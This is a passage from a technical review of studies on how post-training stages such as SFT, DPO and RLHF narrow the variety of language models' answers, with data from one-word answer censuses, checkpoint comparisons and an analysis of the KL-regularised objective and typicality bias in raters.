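Unlike the study of Infinity-Chat, the Census compares models' answers with people's. The human data come from a set of psychological norms published in 2004, which record how many people gave each answer first when asked to name members of a category. The norms cover 20 of the Census categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's first answers.

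The two exceptions were occupations and countries. For occupations, "doctor" made up about a third of the answers from each group. For countries, two thirds of the people, who were American students, named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly chose Japan, France or Canada. Models also hardly ever gave some answers that were common second choices among people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people, but it came up only three times in 828 answers from models.

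Pooling eight answers per model could exaggerate the difference, because each person answered once. So Parikh also counted each model once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This comparison measures convergence across models directly and does not depend on embeddings.

The comparison with the norms is approximate. The students listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give exactly one. American students around 2004 are also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would have widened the gap. The 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious typical member, where models agree most.

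### Common words don't explain it

Word frequency in training text doesn't seem to explain why models give the same answers. Parikh checked the answers against a list of word frequencies in several large collections of text, and the modal answer was the most frequent of the words that models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it was only four of the 828 vegetables that models named. "Serendipity" is rarer than 112 of the other 121 words that models picked. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have made up 12% of answers on average, instead of 63%.

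More common words still tended to get more answers within a category. The test also doesn't rule out the training text as the source of the agreement. People write about potatoes mostly when they cook or grow them, not when they need an example of a vegetable. A base model learns which word tends to follow a request for an example, and an overall word count can't measure that.

### Lightly and heavily tuned models

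The most unusual answers came mainly from models with light post-training and from models that enthusiasts had post-trained to have a different character from the standard assistant. Six of these enthusiast models averaged 2.50 bits, and 11 small open models averaged 2.33. The 53 models from large American laboratories averaged 1.54, and the 27 from Chinese laboratories averaged 1.59. A difference of about one bit means that the higher-scoring group's answers were on average about half as likely among the other models. The lowest scores all belonged to heavily post-trained assistants from large companies.

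Much of this difference comes from models' rare answers rather than the answers they give most often. Parikh repeated the Census with a requested temperature of zero, which should make a model give its top answer every time. WizardLM-2, one of the enthusiasts' models, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 and still had the highest score. But only 58 of the 105 models changed their behaviour. The services that run the others ignored the setting, including those for every Claude model and for GPT models from GPT-5 on.

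A model can also be unusual in a repetitive way. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs. Its per-prompt diversity on these questions was zero, but its answers were not the field's first choice. (Mango was the field's usual substitute for apple.)

The type of answer also matters, because a model can vary its one-word answers widely and still write much the same paragraphs as other models. Phi-4's answers in the Census had by far the highest surprisal, and 32% of them were given by no other model. But in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which used longer answers, the average similarity between Phi-4's own answers was above 0.8 for 78% of queries, a larger share than for the average model. Its answers also had a similarity of 0.81 with those of GPT-4o mini.

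The contrast between lightly and heavily tuned models is consistent with post-training causing convergence, but can't establish that it does. The Census groups models by where they come from, not by a measure of how much post-training they had. The heavily tuned models also tend to be larger and newer, and they come from companies with different data. The Qwen2.5 models suggest that size alone could matter.

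A model's settings also affect how conventional its answers are. Across 25 models that let the user turn off reasoning before the answer, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Twenty-two of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default. Each model's weights were the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain the difference.

### Changes from one release to the next

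Newer models are more conventional than older ones in four of the six families that Parikh followed over several releases.

| Family | Early model (bits) | Some later models (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2.06) | GPT-5 (1.47), GPT-6.1 Sol (1.24) |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro (2.11) | 3.6 Flash (1.13), 3.8 Flash (1.20) |
| Grok | 4.20 (1.82) | 4.5 (1.17), 4.7 (1.20) |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B (1.98) | 3 235B (1.25), 3.8 2.4T (1.20) |
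| DeepSeek | V3-0324 (1.61) | V3.2 (3.23), V4 Pro (1.81) |
| Claude | 3 Haiku (2.29) | Opus 4.5 (1.00), Fable 5 (1.76), Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) |

Claude models' scores also fell at first, reaching the lowest in the Census with the Opus 4 series. Several fifth-generation models then scored higher, including Opus 5 (1.67), but three others stayed low: Opus 5.5 (1.35), Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Sonnet 5 (1.19).

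Across all six families, scores fell slightly with each release. This trend mostly disappeared when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, and what remained could easily be due to chance. The trend was clearer without Claude, but the choice to exclude Claude was made after the results were known. These results don't show a general pattern of each new model being more conventional than the last.

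The DeepSeek models are the most informative about cause. V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model and differ only in continued training and a new recipe for reinforcement learning, yet surprisal doubled from 1.61 bits in V3-0324 to 3.23 bits in V3.2. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. Training after the base model can evidently make a model much more varied as well as less. Several things changed at once, so we don't know which part of that training was responsible.

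Most of the other comparisons are between finished models that differ in both base model and post-training. If they all say "oak", the cause could be shared web text, similar human preferences, or one model's training on another's answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these causes either, and they plan to add base models. Parikh scored saved checkpoints of several open models, which makes it possible to compare one training stage with the next.

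### Claims about the world

One-word answers and metaphors are a narrow test for models that many people now use to look things up. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims instead. They asked 27 chat models from four families about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. For each topic they used 200 requests that people had written, such as a request for an essay. A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped the claims that implied each other.

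They measured diversity as the effective number of claims, calculated from the entropy in the same way as the effective number of answers. Collecting more answers turns up more claims, and this affects a varied model more than a repetitive one. They therefore estimated what share of each model's full range of claims a sample had captured, and cut the samples down until this share was equal. For comparison, they put the top 40 pages from a Google search for each topic through the same process.

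Every model was less varied than the search results. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages, and the real gap is probably larger because the sample of pages was less complete. Part of the gap is to be expected because the forty pages have many authors. The comparison is fair for a reader choosing between a chat model and a search engine, but it doesn't show that a model is less varied than a single human author would be.

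Variety increased over successive releases from late 2022 to 2025 in every family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. The Census found GPT-5 more conventional than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Surprisal is low when a model's first choice matches that of other models. Wright and colleagues counted everything that one model wrote in response to 200 requests, whether or not other models had written it too. GPT-5 could name the same tree as every other model and still mention more facts about trees than its predecessors did.

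Small models made more varied claims than large ones, with an estimated total of about 1,130 effective claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. The measure counts invented facts as new claims, so small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes.

Giving the models passages from web pages along with the request raised the estimated number of effective claims from about 940 to about 1,600. The increase varied by country and was greatest for topics with varied search results. The searches were run in the United States. For five of eight countries, English Wikipedia matched a significantly wider range of the models' claims than the local-language edition did. The local-language edition matched a significantly wider range for none of the eight. The requests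 were in English, which may explain some of this difference.

All 27 models had already been post-trained, so the gap between them and the web pages could have arisen during pretraining or afterwards. Base models can't follow the 200 requests as written, but they could continue the opening lines of essays on the same topics. The variety of claims in those essays would show how much of the gap existed before post-training.

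## Which stage of training removes the variety

Researchers can find out which training stage narrows a chat model's answers by giving the same prompts to copies of the model saved after each stage. In the most thorough test of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues ran 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, ranging from stories and news summaries to mathematics and programming.

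### Three lines from one base model

Olmo 3's developers trained its base model in three ways. The Think models, which reason before they answer, learned to do so at the SFT stage from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a more general set of tasks.

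Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, deleted any reasoning that came before the answer, and measured the embedding distance between the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
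| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages, so the methods alone can't explain the timing. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data instead. The Think models' SFT examples came from only two teachers and covered a narrow range, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources, so these models had more variety when DPO began.

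This comparison has a serious confound, which Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. The 38% in the table is the net result of both rounds, since the first removed 62% and the second restored 24%. Nobody knows how much variety the Instruct examples would have removed from the base model directly. Some of the recovery may also come from retraining a model with narrow output on different data, whatever that data is.

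The second round is still good evidence that SFT does not always narrow a model, because it made answers more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. DPO did not always reduce variety either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct line's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The two lines also ended with similar shares of their original diversity, 38% and 34%. That makes the figures for single stages hard to interpret, because a late stage can only remove what the earlier ones have left. DPO's figure in the Think line is only 4%, for example, but DPO might have removed far more if it had come first. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not how much is left at the end.

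The RL-Zero models kept their variety largely by staying close to the base model, so they are weak evidence that RL-Zero avoids the problem. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected if the stories hadn't improved, and none of their rewards concerned stories. On programming tasks, the models rewarded for code kept less variety than those with the general reward (90% against 100%).

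### The most open-ended tasks

Averages over 15 tasks hide a difference that matters for questions without a right answer.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | −52% | −2% | −61% | −2% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56% | −7% | −47% | −15% |
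| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | −70% | −8% | −20% | −53% |
| Predicting what a program will output (CRUXEval) | −60% | −8% | −9% | −63% |

DPO's large share of the lost variety in the Instruct line comes mostly from tasks like the last two, along with mathematics and factual questions. On the first four tasks, SFT removed most of the variety in both lines, so for stories and contested topics in Olmo 3, preference tuning was the smaller cause.

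PRISM tests whether training imposes a single perspective on topics that people disagree about. By the end of the Think line, diversity had fallen by 78% on these questions and by 79% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues group the two as the steepest falls on questions of value, but TruthfulQA's questions have right answers. Diversity also fell by 80% on one set of news summaries, more than on either benchmark.

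Embedding distance can't show which views disappeared from the PRISM answers, but the measure of contradiction gives a hint. On its scale, where 1 is neutral, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining contradictions were different opinions or incoherence.

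Wording became more varied on some tasks, even as the answers became more similar overall. Over all tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model. But on PRISM, the score for distinct word sequences roughly tripled, from 0.24 to 0.74 for Think and 0.70 for Instruct, and it rose similarly for stories. Some of that rise may come from base models getting stuck in loops, which lowers their scores because a repeated sentence adds no new word sequences. On mathematics and programming, where there are fewer ways to phrase an answer, the score mostly fell.

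Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. They concluded that this recovered no diversity and that the narrowing is therefore in the model's weights. Their figures support this on most tasks, but not on summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, and their win rate against the reference summaries dropped from 38% to 13%.

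### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Losing variety is an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. To check whether correct answers also become less varied, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks where software can check the answers and measured diversity over all 16 answers and over the correct ones only. If training only removes errors, diversity falls across all answers but not among the correct ones. If both measures fall by a similar amount, the correct answers have also become more alike.

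The results for IFEval and HumanEval were at opposite extremes. IFEval tests whether an answer follows an instruction about its form, such as a word limit. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which are then run.

| Embedding distance | All answers: base | All answers: final Instruct | Correct answers: base | Correct answers: final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
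| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

Karouzos and colleagues calculated that 83% of the variety lost on IFEval was among correct answers, which makes sense because thousands of different texts can satisfy a word limit. The share was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks. On HumanEval it was below 10%, so nearly all the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work.

The HumanEval figure may be unreliable. The base model solved few of these problems (its accuracy is 2% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another), so its score for correct answers depends on a small and probably easy set. Embeddings may also miss differences between programs. In a direct comparison of program structure, the score for correct answers fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the Think model on MBPP, a second set of programming problems, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

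### One attempt and sixteen attempts

The benefit users get in exchange for less variety is clearest on GSM8K. The final Think model was right on about 93% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model. Yet every model tested, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training therefore made the model more reliable but hardly changed which problems it could solve.

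This difference matters a great deal to someone who asks once and can't check the answer, and sampling the base model repeatedly recovers only part of it. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of the base model's 16 answers, its accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. The same method raised the Think model's accuracy by less than half a point, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same. On geometry problems, a single attempt by the Think model succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as the base model got at least one of its 16 attempts right (50%).

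Variety is useful here when answers are combined by voting. The Think model, with its reasoning suppressed, and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each got about 49% of algebra problems right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models also differ in other ways, so variety may not fully explain the larger gain.

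Reliability also helps less when the usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. The narrowing removed right answers as well as wrong ones on these questions. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of them, compared with 19.3% for the final Think model.

### Studies that disagree about the stage

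Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of variety to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues' 2024 study for the view that the reward step is responsible on creative tasks, and other work for the view that DPO narrows stories and SFT narrows reasoning. O'Mahony and colleagues had also found that the stages affect next-token predictions and whole outputs differently, so studies could disagree just because they used different measures.

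More recent comparisons mostly suggest that SFT removes more variety than preference tuning does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures variety with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways for a text to continue at each step. For stories, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after preference tuning with DPO or 2.19 with PPO. However, according to the paper, the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe and the size of the model.

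Parikh also ran the One-Word Census on saved checkpoints, with 20 answers to each of the 96 prompts. In every model with intermediate checkpoints, SFT moved the answers closer to those of other models than any other stage did. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among the Census's 105 models. The share was 54% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning.

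Part of that first step is learning to answer the question. A base model that continues the text "Name a tree" may not name one. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six common answers in each category, which can be measured even if the model doesn't produce an answer. The base models already ranked the Census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not increase that percentage, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it raised the favourite's share of the total probability for those answers from 44% to 58%. So the large step at SFT exaggerates how much the model's preferences changed.

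### The same models under two measures

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied longer answers in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They gave the 100 open-ended queries from Jiang and colleagues' experiment to checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, collected 50 answers to each query and compared their embeddings. The answers were already highly similar after SFT, and they concluded that the convergence had happened before any preference tuning. The queries with the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still had the most uniform answers after the later stages.

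This comparison included no base model, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT itself produced. The later stages can be compared with the Census, apparently on the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter checkpoints. The first two rows below convert Parikh's entropies into an effective number of answers.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, effective number of one-word answers | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
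| Tülu 3 8B, effective number of one-word answers | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, similarity of full answers | – | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Tülu 3 8B, similarity of full answers | – | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In Tülu, DPO left one-word answers about as varied as before but made full answers much more alike. Because the models are the same, the disagreement here comes from how variety was measured. DPO may have changed how Tülu writes, for instance by giving its answers a common layout, without changing which tree it names when asked for one.

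Tülu's full answers also fit Fortier and colleagues' conclusion less well than Olmo's do. After SFT, Tülu's answers averaged 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Tülu's answers may therefore have shared few ideas at that stage, and most of the convergence could have happened at DPO, when the average rose to 0.80. The comparison is rough because Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline came from other models' answers. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu had a similar rise, from 0.73 to 0.82.

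Training data probably explains the difference between Olmo and Tülu. After SFT, Olmo's answers were already close to their final similarity, so DPO added little. Tülu's answers were more varied at that point, and DPO brought them to nearly the same level as Olmo's. The Think and Instruct lines show the same pattern. It also fits the early experiments by Kirk and colleagues, where RLHF clearly reduced variety in models whose SFT examples came from many people, but not in those whose examples came from a single tuned model. No experiment has varied the SFT data while holding everything else fixed, but most of these results are consistent with later stages removing much of whatever variety SFT leaves.

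### A threshold that favours the last stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, counted the TruthfulQA questions on which all ten of a model's answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the tuned one. Among other tuned models, it was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3. Comparing base and finished models can't show which stage of training reduced the variety, but Parikh reports that Liu traces the loss to preference tuning.

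Counting only the questions on which all of a model's answers match could make a late training stage look more important than it is. Suppose SFT raises a model's most common answer from 30% to 80% of its answers, and DPO then raises it to 95%. SFT has made the larger change, but the chance that ten answers all match the common one is almost zero before SFT, 11% after it and 60% after DPO. The count would therefore make DPO seem to cause most of the loss of variety. It is unknown whether this effect is large enough to explain Liu's result.

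### Whether SFT creates the narrow answers or selects them

If base models already favour the answers that tuned models repeat, SFT may only bring out a preference that pretraining had produced. Fortier and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected the model to favour. The trained model still favoured certain images. On average, the most common image for a topic, such as a river for time, made up 39% of its metaphors for that topic.

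Fortier and colleagues then added one example per topic. When the example used the image the model already used most, the average share rose to 69%. When it used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it and mostly kept using its earlier image. They concluded that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

That conclusion is too strong, because in the same study the model did pick up the sandwich once it appeared in five to seven copies of the example. Developers' SFT data contains millions of examples, and many of them can push a model toward the same answer. This may have happened with the word "serendipity". Parikh asked the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and its share then fell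 to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but it is the word that a random-word generator returns most often in the examples that simulate the use of software tools. Parikh presents this as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

Base models can give narrow answers without any tuning. Fortier and colleagues had three of them complete a sentence comparing time to something. With a plain opening, the comparisons varied widely. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help", as a chat model's reply might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The most common comparison can change during tuning, since the published sample answers from all three tuned stages of the same Olmo model compare time to a river. Some of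 this narrowness may also come from text on the web written by older chat models.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar kind of selection in 15 random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a number from 1 to 50. They started the model's answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to a drum roll, and drew 2,000 numbers for each. The numbers that base models of Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 gave most often depended on the opening. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same spread of numbers, which closely matched the spread the base model had produced after one particular opening.

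Samanta and colleagues picked the best match from 100 candidates after seeing the results of SFT, which made a close match easier to find. Unlike the other studies' findings, theirs concerns variation between openings. This variation disappeared at SFT, so the model became more consistent when its setting changed, but numbers drawn after a single opening could still vary. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the numbers that were already common. By the end, those numbers had 43% more probability than in the average base distribution for Olmo 2, and 28% more for Tülu 3.

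### Preference tuning inside the SFT data

On most measures, SFT removes more variety than preference tuning in recent open models, and the further loss from preference tuning depends on how much variety is left. But preference tuning may also be indirectly responsible for some of the loss at SFT. The SFT examples for Olmo's Instruct line came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and any narrowness copied from those models would appear as a loss at SFT in a comparison of checkpoints. To separate this inherited narrowness from the effect of SFT itself, researchers would need to train two models from the same base, one on answers by many human writers and the other on answers by a preference-tuned model, and then apply the same DPO stage to both.

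## Why training on preferences favours the most familiar answer

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's answers narrow, but not why preference tuning would narrow them. People who compare two stories choose the one they think is better, without being asked to favour the more ordinary one. The cause could be the training objective, people's judgements, or the way training searches for a good model. The objective is the easiest to examine because it has an exact solution.

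### The best possible model under the objective

For a single prompt, the objective that RLHF and DPO share is to maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Both parts are averages over answers drawn from π, so they combine into one:

E[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ].

Taking out a factor of −β, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β), gives

−β · E[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

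This is nearly another KL divergence, between π and the product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The product isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is now −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z, where the last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

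*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to updating a belief. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the reward acts as evidence. Without the KL penalty there is no prior, and maximising the reward makes the model put all its probability on the top-scoring answer.

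Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. A model that starts with the four favourite animals at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 will keep those probabilities if all four earn the same reward, whatever the value of β. If bad answers lose probability, the equally good ones gain it in proportion to their starting probabilities. The objective therefore narrows the range of equally good answers only if their rewards differ.

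Even a slight preference among raters can greatly change how often the model gives each answer. If raters prefer one answer to another 52.5% of the time, which is close to indifference, the reward gap is 0.1. With β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds of the model giving the preferred answer over the other by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| | Reference model | Dog scores 0.1 more than the rest | Octopus scores 0.1 more than the rest |
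|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Octopus | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

A small reward bonus halves the effective number of answers if it goes to the most common answer, but leaves that number unchanged if it goes to the rarest. Preference tuning's effect on variety therefore depends on whether the reward tends to favour answers that are already common.

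### A target with one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that commonly used settings give π*, the objective's best solution, a single peak. On this view, collapse is a sign that training has worked, because the best solution is itself narrow.

One of their reasons is that developers often use a very weak penalty. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as an equally familiar rival. The other reason is that in tasks with checkable answers, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. Correct answers then keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a solution that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer whatever the value of β.

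Only the weak penalty destroys variety. Equal rewards preserve whatever variety the reference model had among correct answers but add none. GX-Chen and colleagues treat both as collapse because they call a distribution "multimodal" only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. A model that kept its reference proportions exactly could fail that test.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the two enter the solution only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.001 with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore can't be compared directly with a β of 0.05 and a reward model whose scores differ by several points.

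Raising β can also reduce variety. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0. Their log-probabilities under the reference model are −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers become equally likely when β is 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. The rarer answer is more likely below that value and the familiar one is more likely above it, so raising β past 0.13 makes this pair less even.

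A mild preference among raters could be enough to produce a very large gap in probability between options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. If raters prefer one option about two thirds of the time, the reward gap is about 0.7, and at β = 0.05 that would be enough to turn even odds into odds of about a million to one. The study doesn't show that preference tuning caused the gaps it found.

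### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that rewards favour common answers because raters like familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias and base the idea on findings from psychology. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a measure of familiarity, they use the log-probability that a base model gives to an answer. The reward is then

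r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version has a further term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) In the solution for π*, the bias contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref(y) / β), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. This combines with the π_ref(y) already there:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ).

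Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the tuned model's probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the power is 3. The cubes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. Dividing by that total gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, the values in the tuned column of the original favourite-animal example.

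The bias needed for this is hard to notice in any single judgement. The dog answer earns 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, more reward than the octopus answer, so raters would prefer it 53.5% of the time. They would prefer the dog answer to the cat answer only 50.7% of the time.

### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5, and fitted a regression to predict which answer in each pair was rated more helpful.

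The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of being judged more helpful by 42% with Llama and 47% with GLM. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49. The bias is therefore very unlikely to be a chance result. More judgements from similar raters wouldn't remove it, because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, effects of this kind persist as preference datasets grow.

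*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check, which used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets but didn't control for quality. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The agreement was weakest, at 52% to 56%, for people's judgements of Reddit summaries, the kind of data Kirk and colleagues used when they found a large loss of variety. Typicality bias may therefore explain only part of that loss.

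Some of the α estimated from HelpSteer could reflect a preference for good writing rather than for familiar text. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or more complete, and those qualities may also make its text more predictable. The regressions adjusted for correctness but not for these qualities or for length.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression estimated α from the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer, a bias on the average gives a power of 1 + α/(200β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the power is 1.06, compared with 12.4 if the estimated α goes straight into the original formula.

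A power of 1.06 is roughly like sampling at a temperature of 0.95, a change few readers would notice. Even at β = 0.01, the power would be only about 1.3. If the estimate applies to answers of every length, typicality bias could easily make a model repeat the same animal, but it would be a weak explanation for 16 nearly identical summaries. The estimate may not hold for one-word answers, because raters may respond differently to a single word than to the much longer answers typical of these datasets.

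### Typicality bias in reward models and AI judges

The bias can only affect RLHF if the reward model learns it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour text to which one particular language model assigns an unusually high probability compared with other models. This preference for a particular model's style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. These figures don't measure how much reward models favour text to which every language model assigns a high probability.

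Developers also use language models to label preference data, and these judges may have a similar bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favoured answers from their own model family, and they gave the tokens in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The adjustment can't show whether the judges chose those answers because the answers were predictable.

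The preference for predictable text seems to be small in stories. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter model families judge which story was better in 200 pairs each, controlling for length. On an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model was only about two percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story than it would have been with no such preference. The preference was about the same after DPO. The Zephyr judges slightly preferred the less predictable story, although this could be chance. Labels from small judges like these would therefore add little typicality bias on stories, but the study didn't test human raters or larger judges.

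### Combining raters who disagree

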